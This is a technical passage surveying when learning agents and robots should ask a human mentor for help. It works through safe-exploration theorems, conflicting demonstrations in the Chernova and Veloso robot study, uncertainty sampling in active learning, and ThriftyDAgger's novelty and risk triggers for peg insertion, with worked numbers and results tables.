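For example, with L = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 questions and 100,000 sections, at least 90% of the sections never receive a question. Each wrong guess has only a 0.0000025 chance of causing failure on average, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so it gets through the whole run about a third of the time, while the mentor always does. With a trillion rounds, 100 million questions and 10 billion sections, the agent's chance of getting through falls to about four in a million.

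The mentor's policy in this construction is a list of unrelated facts that grows with the number of rounds. A guarantee is possible only if the class of candidate policies is simpler than that.

### What the guarantee costs

Plaut and colleagues use two standard measures of how complex a class of policies is. The VC dimension is the largest number of states that the class can label in every possible combination. For example, the rule "shift left if the nearest car is closer than c metres, otherwise stay", where c is unknown, has a VC dimension of 1, because no value of c gives "stay" for a nearer car and "left" for a farther one. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing the states. For the same rule it is infinite, because the opponent can keep picking a state in the middle of the range where c might still lie.

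The positive theorem requires local generalisation, a known class that contains the mentor's policy, and one of two further conditions. Either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the states are "smooth", meaning they come from distributions that never concentrate too heavily on a small region. Either condition also makes ordinary online learning possible, where mistakes are harmless. So if an agent could learn a policy by making harmless mistakes, it can also learn it when mistakes are fatal, provided it has a mentor and can apply the mentor's answers to similar states.

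If the state consists of n numbers, then apart from constants and logarithms,

regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions ≈ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The table applies these formulas to a million rounds, with distances scaled so that the states span a range of about 1.

| Numbers in the state | Distance threshold | Wrong actions | Questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 4 (as for the highway car) | 0.05 | 5 | 460,000 | 0.22 |
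| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

In one dimension, 100 wrong actions, each adding at most 0.0001, account for the regret of 0.01. The agent asks nearly all its questions at random and only about 10,000 because of distance. In ten dimensions, the agent asks in 72% of rounds, and the bound on regret is still 0.52. Reducing that bound to 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds, because the number of stored states needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

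These figures are too low because they leave out a factor of log T in the theorem's bound on regret. For a million rounds, log T is about 14, which raises 0.01 to 0.14 and 0.52 to more than 7. Regret can never exceed 1, so the bound for ten dimensions provides no guarantee.

The agent also becomes safe faster than it stops needing help. In these formulas, the share of rounds in which it asks for help is the square root of its regret, whatever the dimension. An agent with a regret of 0.01 asks in 10% of rounds, and one with a regret of 0.0001 still asks in 1%.

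The total regret is lower for a longer run, even though a longer run has more opportunities for a crash, because the agent's settings depend on T. In one dimension, an agent set up for 1,000 rounds uses a distance threshold of 0.01 and has a regret of about 0.1. An agent set up for a million rounds uses a threshold a hundred times stricter.

### Mentors who do not always give the same answer

The proof assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed and deterministic, so asking twice in the same state always gives the same answer. This rules out the conflicting labels that make a state ambiguous. If the mentor tossed a coin to choose between two actions, no candidate policy could predict more than half the answers on average, and the limit on wrong actions would no longer hold.

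Under local generalisation, disagreement between nearby answers is even a reason not to ask. Suppose the mentor stayed in lane at 12 metres and shifted left at 13. At 12.5 metres, both actions are within 0.5 × L of the mentor's own choice, so the agent can take either. This makes sense if the mentor switches between the two actions around that distance and both are reasonably safe. But if the mentor stayed in lane at 12 metres because of a car alongside that the state omits, shifting left at 12.5 could cause a crash. The proof doesn't cover that case, because local generalisation is false there.

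*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) allows for a teacher who chooses actions at random. The agent starts with a list of possible models of the teacher, each of which gives a probability for every action. It updates the probability of each model from the teacher's answers and keeps the most plausible ones. It then performs each action with the lowest probability that any of these plausible models assigns to it, and asks the teacher with the remaining probability.

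Suppose two models are plausible. If both give "left" and "stay" a 50% chance, the lowest probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. They add up to 1, so the agent picks each action half the time, as the teacher would, and never asks. If one model gives "left" 90% and the other gives it 20%, the lowest probabilities are 0.2 for "left" and 0.1 for "stay". They add up to 0.3, so the agent asks the remaining 70% of the time. Once the agent knows the probabilities, it therefore asks only when the models' probabilities differ, however random the teacher's choices are.

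Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agency. An employee chooses restaurants for three clients by deciding on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² (about 530,000) possible models. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their preferences. In 20 simulations of 32,768 time steps each, no client quit, and the agent asked for help about 487 times per simulation on average, or on roughly 4% of the steps when a client needed a restaurant.

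The agent also acted cautiously. After 1,000 steps of one simulation, the employee would have chosen a particular combination of features for one client 22% of the time. Under one plausible model, the probability was only 11%, so the agent chose that combination 11% of the time.

The proven guarantees are far weaker than these results. One theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking over all time. For the travel agency, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Another shows that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the teacher in control is also unlikely with the agent in control, but the bound on the agent's probability shrinks much more slowly than the teacher's probability. Both papers assume that the true policy is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. If the true policy is missing, all the plausible models might predict the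 same wrong action, and the agent would not ask. However, their method does not need a measure of distance or local generalisation.

### Saying "I don't know" instead of guessing

In an older approach, *Knows What It Knows* (2008) by Li, Littman and Walsh, a learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", and it observes the outcome whenever it answers "I don't know". With high probability, all its predictions must be accurate, and the number of times it declines to answer must be limited.

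The simplest method keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. It makes a prediction when they all agree and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The outcome observed after each "I don't know" rules out at least one hypothesis. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one customer starts fights and another always prevents them. With ten customers, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. Memorising the result for every group of customers could require saying it 1,024 times.

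This learner can sometimes infer what it needs to know about a new state from states it has already seen. For example, each section of a route might have three known features and a cost that is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. Once the learner has seen that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1, it can subtract to find that [0, 1, 1] costs 2. It can also work out that [10, 10, 10] costs 30, although a distance test would flag that section as unfamiliar, but it can't work out the cost of [0, 0, 1]. When a learner has no such rule, distance is a substitute for this kind of reasoning.

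The outcomes can also be random, if the task is to estimate their probability. To be 95% sure of estimating a coin's chance of heads to within 0.1, the learner needs at most 185 tosses. After that, it no longer outputs "I don't know", even if the coin is fair and the next toss is unpredictable. If the outcomes are a teacher's answers, an ambiguous state can therefore be fully known, in the sense that the learner knows the proportions of the answers but not which action to take.

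A learner that must never be wrong can need to ask for help very often. Suppose a rule has the form "yes, if all of these conditions hold", and the learner has to find out which of n conditions matter. A learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes while learning the rule, but one that may not guess might have to say "I don't know" about 2^(n/2) times. With 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with about a million requests for help. Plaut and colleagues avoid needing so many requests by allowing wrong actions and limiting the harm each one does.

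### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 theorem compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of states. This misses an important kind of harm, which is getting into a bad state in the first place. If the agent drives into a ditch, it then only has to act as well as the mentor would in the ditch. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when some actions cannot be undone, and the 2025 follow-up shows that it can.

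Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help can only guess which is which. In their model, the agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. An agent that chooses Hell while its mentor chooses Heaven misses almost all the reward its mentor gets.

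The algorithm has the same structure, with random questions and the same-action distance test. The new part of the proof applies local generalisation to the transition to the next state. If the agent reuses an answer from a nearby state, the probabilities of the next state change only slightly, so the agent mostly stays where the mentor would have gone over the whole run. In the worst case, one departure ruins every later round, as with compounding errors in imitation learning. The lost reward is therefore at most T + 1 times the total regret for catastrophes.

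For a million rounds in one dimension, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 32,000 questions and loses about 32,000 of a possible million points of reward. Its regret for catastrophes is 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the earlier algorithm, which asked three times as many questions. In ten dimensions, the number of questions and the points lost both rise to about 530,000.

The authors say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation and needs perfect distances, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that starting with a set of demonstrations, as most robots do, could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would not have to explore the whole space by asking.

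### Doing nothing, or expecting the worst

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask. It can either follow an existing policy or do nothing, which is always safe and earns zero reward. The policy works well in one familiar state. Its reward changes only gradually with distance from that state, but can be arbitrarily bad far away. The agent tries the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar state, and stops using it wherever it proves harmful. The agent's average regret approaches zero if the states are all drawn from one fixed distribution. If every state is very far from the familiar one, no algorithm can do well, because there is no safe place to experiment. The agent also learns nothing by doing nothing, whereas it could learn from a mentor's answer.

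Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the mentor but drop the distance test. Their agent maximises reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designer makes the agent treat a reward of −L as possible too. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new situation and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below. With L = 99, a 2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this, even if the agent would otherwise expect the maximum reward. The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times, less often as time goes on, to learn from what the mentor does.

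Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor. They also prove that if an event has a simple enough description, the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes it before a mentor has. This rules out disasters with simple enough descriptions if no mentor would cause them.

The ideal version of this agent considers every computable environment, which no real computer can do. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines whether an agent using a learned predictor would hand over control at the same moments as the ideal one. It derives a margin of prediction error within which the decision stays the same. But it notes that the situations that matter most for safety may be rare in training, so the predictor may have been trained on little data from the states where the agent should hand over control.

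## An obstacle passed on either side: conflicting demonstrations

Plaut and colleagues' guarantees assume a mentor who always gives the same answer in the same state. Human teachers often give different answers, and not always by mistake. A robot walking straight towards a post in an empty room can pass it on either side, and a teacher with no reason to prefer one side will sometimes choose left and sometimes right. Left and right are equivalent actions, meaning different actions that are equally good in the same state.

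Chernova used this task to study conflicting demonstrations. A QRIO humanoid had to walk round a coloured post using three actions, forward, left and right, each moving it about 10 centimetres. Its state was its position relative to the post, as reported by a noisy vision system. The teacher could also choose when to turn. Between about a metre and half a metre from the post, another step forward could be just as good as a step to either side.

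### Why the questions never stop

Suppose the teacher goes left half the time. After n answers at roughly the same spot, the share of "left" answers has a standard error (typical random error) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which is 0.25 after 4 answers and 0.05 after 100. By then the robot knows the share quite precisely, but it is still close to one half. If the robot asks whenever its confidence is below 0.9, it will still ask after 100 answers, as it did after 4.

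The robot may stop asking early by chance. Four answers all agree one time in eight, and the robot might then always pass the post on that side, which does no harm here. After 100 answers, a share of 0.9 for either side is practically impossible.

Chernova and Veloso's adjustable threshold, the average confidence of the held-out errors, doesn't solve the problem either. The labels in front of the post are random, so wrong predictions there have about the same confidence as right ones. If most of the errors come from this region, the threshold falls in the middle of the region's confidence scores, and the robot keeps asking for help in roughly half of the states there. Chernova writes that the algorithm would collect an infinite number of overlapping demonstrations.

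Entropy also stays high at the post, as does variance for a policy that outputs a steering angle. Neither measure can therefore distinguish a state where either side is acceptable from one where the policy doesn't know what to do.

### Four causes of conflicting labels

Besides equivalent actions, conflicting demonstrations can come from an inconsistent teacher, sensor noise, or something the teacher sees but the robot doesn't. Chernova points out that in every case the robot receives nearly identical states with different labels. But the value of another answer from the teacher depends on the cause, and an answer that teaches the policy nothing may still prevent an accident.

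| Cause | Does another label improve the policy? | Does asking help right now? | What would help more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent actions | No | No, either action is fine | Keep both actions as valid options |
| Inconsistent teacher | Yes, at first | Less and less | Follow the majority, or have the teacher review the conflict |
| Sensor noise | A little | Yes, if the teacher sees the true state | A better sensor, or several readings |
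| Something only the teacher sees | No | Yes | Add the missing feature to the state |

Suppose the teacher always means to go left but presses the wrong key one time in five. After nine answers, the majority is right 98% of the time and a new answer only 80%, so the robot would do better to act on the majority than to follow a new answer. But its confidence settles at 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.9 it keeps asking.

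Sensor noise can make a consistent teacher's demonstrations appear to conflict. Suppose the teacher goes left whenever the robot is left of the post's centre, and right otherwise. If the robot is 2 centimetres to the left and its position readings have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, 34% of the readings will put it on the wrong side. Collecting more labels won't reduce that share. Averaging 25 readings with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation to 1 centimetre and the share on the wrong side to about 2%.

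**The teacher may see something the robot does not.** If a person is approaching on the left and the robot tracks only the post, "right" may be the only safe answer. The remedy is to add a feature that detects people, just as the highway car needed a feature for the neighbouring lane that its state omitted.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating uncertainty estimates, suggests a general test for choosing between more labels and more features. If epistemic uncertainty dominates across a data set, collecting more labels is more promising. If aleatoric uncertainty dominates, measuring more features of each example is more promising, provided there are good candidates. The test can't identify equivalent actions, which also appear as aleatoric uncertainty. If the teacher chooses between them arbitrarily, no additional sensor will help predict the choice.

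The robot could separate the causes much faster by asking a different question, such as "Would the other side have been all right too?" The teacher might reply that it would, that one of the earlier demonstrations was a mistake, or that somebody was in the way. More labels could not provide that information. Chernova and Veloso propose clarification questions as future work, along with replaying past demonstrations so that the teacher can reconsider them. Robots that follow spoken instructions can ask similar questions when an instruction is unclear.

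### Learning the choice itself

In *Learning equivalent action choices from demonstration*, Chernova and Veloso (2008) extended their algorithm so that the robot can learn that several actions are acceptable. They wanted the teacher to keep demonstrating one action at a time, because an explicit "choose at random" action would need consistent demonstrations of its own, and listing every valid action each time would take the teacher more effort.

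Their solution is an option class, an extra label such as "left or right" that the algorithm creates for itself. Each time the robot retrains, it follows these steps:

1. Train the classifier and find all demonstrations with confidence below the threshold.
2. Calculate the average distance from a demonstration to its nearest neighbour, and multiply it by 1.5.
3. Link any two low-confidence demonstrations that are closer together than this distance. Each connected group is a candidate.
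4. If a group has more than three demonstrations and at least two different actions, temporarily relabel all of them with an option class.
5. Retrain the classifier with the new labels and use the result to control the robot.
6. Restore the original labels in the training set.

Because of the last step, the robot has to find each option class again at every update, so a class that arose from too little data can disappear as more arrives. The algorithm also doesn't count a demonstration labelled "left" as an error if it falls in the "left or right" region. Otherwise these points would raise the confidence threshold and make the robot start asking for help again. When the robot enters an option region, it picks an action at random, weighted by how often each was demonstrated there.

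To test the method, Chernova recorded 50 complete walks around the post and gave them to the algorithm in 20 random orders, with and without option classes. A policy counted as complete if it was confident everywhere.

| Average over 20 runs | Without option classes | With option classes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in a complete policy | 20% | 90% |
| Demonstrations used | 100 | 67 |
| Demonstrations the robot requested | 96 | 56 |
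| Corrections by the teacher | 4 | 11 |
| Demonstrations in the regions of conflict | 43 | 15 |

The regions of conflict account for 28 of the 33 demonstrations saved. One learned policy had four option classes, including a small region where all three actions were allowed, while another had only one option class and slightly favoured passing on the right. The real robot got round the post with all three of Chernova's example policies.

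Completeness is a weak measure of success, because a robot that never asked for help would score 100%. The result shows that option classes stop the endless questions, and the robot trials show that the resulting behaviour was acceptable in this task. Both sides of the post were safe, so the experiment didn't test what happens when demonstrations conflict for another reason.

The algorithm assumes that every action demonstrated in a region of conflict is valid. In the highway example, which has ten demonstrations on a line, the car asks for help between 8 and 17 metres. The four demonstrations in that range are "left" at 10 and 13 metres and "stay" at 12 and 15. Neighbours are at most 2 metres apart, within the limit of 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 metres, so they form an option class. The car then chooses between "left" and "stay" by coin toss. If the teacher stayed in lane at 12 metres because another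 vehicle was alongside, the car will steer into such a vehicle half the time.

Copying the proportions also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher presses the wrong key one time in five, the robot goes the wrong way one time in five, even though a majority vote would correct the error. An engineer should therefore check that the actions are equivalent before letting an option class replace a request for help.

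### Conflicting evidence in active learning

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label. Sharma and Bilgic (2016), in *Evidence-based uncertainty sampling for active learning*, found that labels were much more useful where the evidence conflicted than where it was lacking. Their finding only seems to contradict the example of the post, because they meant something different by conflict.

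They started from uncertainty sampling, a standard method that requests a label for the example whose predicted probability is closest to one half. They noted that a model can be undecided about heart disease because one test is strong evidence for it and another is strong evidence against it, or because no test is informative. For each example, they multiplied the likelihood ratios of all the features that favour one class, and did the same for the other class.

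Suppose one test result is 20 times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, and another is 20 times as likely in healthy patients as in sick ones. The product of the two ratios is 400. If each ratio were only 1.1, the product would be 1.21. If sick and healthy patients are equally common, the model gives a 50% chance of disease in both cases, although the evidence conflicts in the first case and is lacking in the second.

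The experiments used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class. The eight data sets ranged from 3,772 to 61,488 examples and covered spam, handwriting, house prices, text, thyroid disease, embryology, letter recognition and chemistry. Each run began with ten labels and added one at a time, up to a limit of 500. At every step, the algorithm took the ten most uncertain of 250 random candidates and chose either the one with the most conflict or the one with the least evidence. Each data set had 25 runs.

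Judged by how well the classifier ranked examples, choosing conflict beat ordinary uncertainty sampling on seven of the eight data sets, and choosing a lack of evidence lost on seven. The savings in labels were sometimes large:

| Target | Most conflict | Ordinary uncertainty sampling | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 80% AUROC | 59 labels | 199 | Not reached with 500 |
| Handwriting, 90% accuracy | 71 labels | 344 | Not reached with 500 |
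| Thyroid disease, F1 score of 65% | 100 labels | 127 | 345 |

The F1 score combines the share of sick patients the classifier finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct.

The conflict here is between features of one example, not between labels that people gave to similar examples. People can find such examples easy to label. Five volunteers labelled 200 film reviews, half chosen for conflicting features and half for lack of evidence. They were right on 93.6% of the conflicting reviews, taking about 40 seconds each, and on 95% of the others, taking about 37 seconds each. The difference in time was not significant.

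Sharma and Bilgic also explain why labelling these cases helped. For naive Bayes, they prove in simple cases that conflicting examples have a lower density under the trained model than examples that lack evidence, and simulations with ten features showed the same pattern. The model's estimates also varied more for conflicting examples. In one comparison, both examples had an average predicted probability of 0.49, but the variance was 0.10 for the conflicting one and 0.05 for the other. The apparent conflict was based on few labels and was more likely to be wrong.

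In robot-policy terms, their conflicting examples therefore resemble unfamiliar states more than ambiguous ones. A post with 100 evenly split labels is closer to their other category, because the estimate is stable and more labels may not settle the question. Their experiments are consistent with the idea that a label helps most where the model has little data.

Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning*, criticise the measure because it ignores how common each class is. They also question the use of uncertainty sampling with naive Bayes. In their example, the algorithm keeps requesting labels for the most ambiguous of four possible inputs, which distorts its estimates for the others. For one of those, the correct class has a true probability of 63%, but the classifier ends up giving it 45% and predicts the wrong class.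 A policy that keeps asking about one ambiguous state can therefore get worse in other states, as well as waste the teacher's time.

### Learning later and acting now

Even if Sharma and Bilgic had studied conflicting labels, their result would not show when a robot should ask for help. Their algorithm can choose any example from a pool, does no harm by leaving one unlabelled, and succeeds if its later predictions are better on average. A robot has to deal with the state it is in, and a wrong action can cause harm before any later improvement matters.

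For example, with the nearest vehicle 20 metres behind it, the car is fully confident, so uncertainty sampling would not shortlist that state, even though the car needs help. If that state never occurred again, the teacher's answer might not improve future performance, but it could still prevent a bad lane change.

In some ambiguous states, asking for help can protect someone even if the answer has no training value. When a person is approaching on one side of the post, another label won't teach the robot when to go right, but following it protects that person. A designer who suppressed every request with no training value would remove this protection. When nobody is near the post, the answer neither improves the policy nor protects anyone.

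### Recent evidence on which labels to request

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) found a clear advantage for epistemic uncertainty on small ImageNet pictures for which the exact uncertainties were available. With the same number of labels, choosing images by epistemic uncertainty improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing them by entropy, and it reached the same intermediate performance with 47.8% fewer labels. An engineer with real data has to estimate epistemic uncertainty, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

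*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that active learning benefited most from measuring disagreement between models about the predicted label, rather than about the exact probabilities. If one model gives "left" a 60% chance and another gives it 95%, both would turn left, and resolving the difference may not change the robot's action. If they give it 10% and 90%, a label could decide which way the robot turns.

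In the November 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty at choosing examples to label, and the best strategy was to choose those with the smallest margin between the top two classes. They suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near decision boundaries, where labels are informative. This explanation is plausible if the teacher switches from "stay" to "left" at some distance from the obstacle and the robot has to find out where. It doesn't apply if the teacher passes the obstacle on an arbitrary side, even though the margin is small in that case too.

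*Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) found evidence for both views. Requesting labels for the objects with the least label information covered the data broadly and worked better than choosing at random. Choosing by entropy could select too many ambiguous objects, whose noisy labels made the results worse. The paper still concludes that both kinds of uncertainty are relevant.

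A learner also needs some ambiguous examples. In *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), choosing examples to label by total variance often wasted labels on irreducible noise, but choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone left too few noisy examples for the model to learn how noisy they were. Including aleatoric uncertainty at a reduced weight worked better than either. Similarly, a robot needs a few answers at the post to discover that its teacher uses both sides. If the teacher is equally likely to pick either side each time, the chance that ten answers all agree is only about one in 500. After ten answers, the robot would almost certainly have seen both sides and would learn more by asking why the answers differ than by requesting an eleventh.

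## Peg insertion with ThriftyDAgger: asking in novel or risky states

At the post, the teacher's answers conflicted and either side was fine. When a robot threads a ring over a peg, a small error wedges the ring against the side of the peg. The state is neither unfamiliar nor ambiguous, since every demonstration passes through the same few positions and shows the same movement. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives the robot a third reason to ask for help, which is that it will probably fail if it carries on alone.

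### Who decides when a person takes over

ThriftyDAgger belongs to interactive imitation learning, in which a person keeps teaching a policy while it runs. Much of this field builds on DAgger, which Ross and colleagues tested on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. DAgger has no rule for when to ask for help, because it collects a label from the teacher in every state the policy visits. At each time step, a weighted coin toss determines whether the teacher's action or the policy's takes effect.

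A computer program can teach this way without trouble, but when a human driver turns the wheel, the car sometimes doesn't respond. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) ran DAgger with a human driver. The driver's actions took effect on 85% of time steps in the first round of training and 44% in the fifth, and the policies became less stable in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver felt the lost inputs as a lag in the controls and steered differently, which made the labels worse.

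In their alternative, human-gated DAgger, the person watches the robot, takes over when it seems to be in an unsafe state, and keeps control until it is safe again. The algorithm records labels only during these takeovers. Because the person judges when to intervene, they have to watch all the time and react quickly. Kelly and colleagues also logged how much an ensemble of policies disagreed at each takeover, and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. They prefer this to Chernova and Veloso's threshold of three times the average distance, which they call ad hoc, but they used their own threshold only to assess the finished policy.

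In robot-gated methods, the robot makes the request. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the policy's action will differ from the teacher's by more than a set amount. The robot asks for help when the network predicts that it will. In the paper's racing simulator, the difference was in steering angle.

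Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, objected that the same difference between the policy's action and the teacher's can be harmless on open ground and disastrous next to a wall. Their policy may act only if its action is close to the teacher's (the discrepancy rule) and the members of an ensemble agree with each other (the doubt rule). They treat doubt as a proxy for danger because they assume that teachers avoid dangerous states, which are therefore rare in the training data. That assumption fails for peg insertion, because the teacher has to enter dangerous states every time. The discrepancy rule also needs the teacher's action for comparison, so the teacher has to stay involved even when the ensemble agrees.

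### Novelty, risk and a budget of requests

In the main ThriftyDAgger experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring from a random position and thread it over a fixed peg. A person first gave 30 demonstrations, containing 2,687 state-action pairs. After that, the method estimated how novel and how risky each state was.

ThriftyDAgger measures the novelty of a state by how much five networks disagree about the action to take there. Each network is trained on a different random resample of the demonstrations, and novelty is the variance of their outputs, averaged over the components of the action. For example, if the networks output sideways gripper movements of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5 mm, the variance of that component is 1.2. If they output 2.9, 3, 3, 3 and 3.1 mm, it is 0.004.

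Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task:

risk = 1 − Q(state, action)

Q is the output of another network. Its training target is 1 if the task is complete, and otherwise 0.9999 times its own estimate for the next state. A robot that always succeeds 100 steps later would have a Q of 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.99, and a risk of 0.01. If it succeeds half the time, its risk is about 0.5. To keep the estimate up to date, the robot made ten test attempts after every 2,000 steps of training. Successful demonstrations alone cannot show where the robot fails, so somebody has to let it try and record the outcome. This is easy in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

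The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk is above its threshold. Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only in states similar to those it was trained on, and rely on novelty to detect unfamiliar ones.

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from a budget, which is the share of time steps at which the supervisor is willing to receive a request. Hoque and colleagues set it to 1%. Suppose the robot has visited 5,000 states under its own control. The method sorts their risk estimates and takes the 4,950th smallest as the threshold, so that only 50 states (1%) lie above it. It does the same for novelty. Because either novelty or risk can trigger a request, the total request rate could reach 2%. In the experiment, the rates were 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk.

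A budget is easier to choose than a variance threshold, but it doesn't reflect how bad a failure would be, whereas Chow's rule weighs the harm of an error against the burden of asking. If the robot is poor at the task, the riskiest 1% of states might all have a risk above 0.95, so the robot would carry on alone at a risk of 0.9.

The conditions for handing control back to the robot are stricter. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for the states the robot has visited. If that median is 0.2, a risk of 0.5 is too low to trigger a request but too high to end a takeover. Without this gap, control could pass back and forth every few steps when the risk hovered around 0.62.

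### A familiar step that often fails

Suppose the policy's sideways error has a standard deviation of 2 mm everywhere. On the way to the peg, an error of 20 mm does no harm, so practically every movement succeeds. But if the ring has only 2 mm of clearance on either side of the peg, about 32% of attempts to fit it miss.

Neither measurement from Confident Execution would reveal the difference, because in both places the nearest demonstration is close and the neighbouring demonstrations agree on the action. The five networks may also agree, because they learned from much the same data. SafeDAgger's predicted difference from the teacher is 2 mm in both places, so a threshold strict enough to trigger a request at the peg would also trigger requests all the way to it. Only the risk estimate changes, from nearly 0 to about 0.32.

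The robot also needs a different kind of help. Labeling a single action would not get the ring over the peg, so the person takes control until the difficult part is over. The takeover can also improve the policy, even though the state was already familiar. If the extra examples halve the error to 1 mm, the share of misses falls from 32% to 5%.

ThriftyDAgger has no separate trigger for conflicting labels. Each network learns to minimise its squared error, so if half the demonstrations pass a post 10 cm to the left and half pass it 10 cm to the right, the prediction that minimises the error is 0, which steers the robot into the post. The networks may disagree while there are few demonstrations, which the method would count as novelty, but with many they all predict the average. The robot then asks for help only if its risk estimate reflects that this action fails. A harmless conflict therefore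 need not cause endless questions, but the robot may have to hit the post several times before the estimate is useful. EnsembleDAgger avoids the issue by assuming that the teacher mostly has one preferred action.

### How well it worked in 2021

Hoque and colleagues trained each method on the peg task for 10,000 steps. They then tested the robot in 100 attempts alone and another 20 with a person available to take over. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with a stricter condition for handing control back.

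| Method | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) | Takeovers in training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 334 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 82 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 124 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 60 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 87 | 936 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 84 | 4,153 |

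A policy trained on demonstrations alone, with 50% more of them, succeeded 24 times.

Removing either trigger reduced solo success from 73 to 49. When help was available, the robot succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts without the novelty trigger and 18 of 20 without the risk trigger. Removing novelty therefore seems to have hurt more, although 20 attempts are too few to be sure. A robot without the novelty trigger has to rely on its risk estimate in unfamiliar states, where that estimate is least reliable.

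The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking at better moments, because ThriftyDAgger's long takeovers also gave it more training data. Including the original demonstrations, it learned from 6,840 human actions, compared with 4,392 for HG-DAgger. More data was not enough by itself, since the version without novelty also had more than HG-DAgger and did worse. But a fairer test would have given every method the same number of human actions, as some later studies do.

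Even with a 1% budget for requests, the person controlled the arm for 42% of the training, because each takeover lasted 49 steps on average.

### The cost of interrupting someone

Whether a few long takeovers are better than many short ones depends on how much each interruption costs. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on a supervisor as

burden = number of takeovers × (switching delay + actions per takeover)

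The delay is the number of time steps lost in switching to human control and back. For the training runs in the table, ThriftyDAgger's burden is 84 × delay + 4,153, and SafeDAgger's is 334 × delay + 1,540. ThriftyDAgger's burden is therefore lower only if the delay is more than about ten steps. LazyDAgger's burden is lower than ThriftyDAgger's at any delay, but its robot succeeded much less often.

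Hoque and colleagues studied how interruptions affect people by having ten participants each supervise three simulated robots on the peg task for 350 time steps. Participants played a memory card game whenever no robot was asking for help, except with HG-DAgger, where they had no game and watched all three robots at once.

| Method | Tasks completed by the robots | Takeovers | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
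| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | No game |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

SafeDAgger interrupted its supervisors about once every 16 steps, and ThriftyDAgger about once every 44. A robot had to wait while the person was helping another one, so unnecessary requests slowed the whole group. Participants reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. With HG-DAgger, participants could give the robots their full attention but still completed only 5.1 tasks, which suggests that watching three robots for signs of trouble is hard even with nothing else to do.

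The last test used a real surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs using only camera images. After training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10, and a policy trained only on demonstrations in none. With help available, ThriftyDAgger's and HG-DAgger's policies succeeded every time. A difference of two attempts is weak evidence that ThriftyDAgger is better, but the results show that the robot's requests for help were about as useful as a person's decisions about when to step in.

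### Asking less as the robot improves

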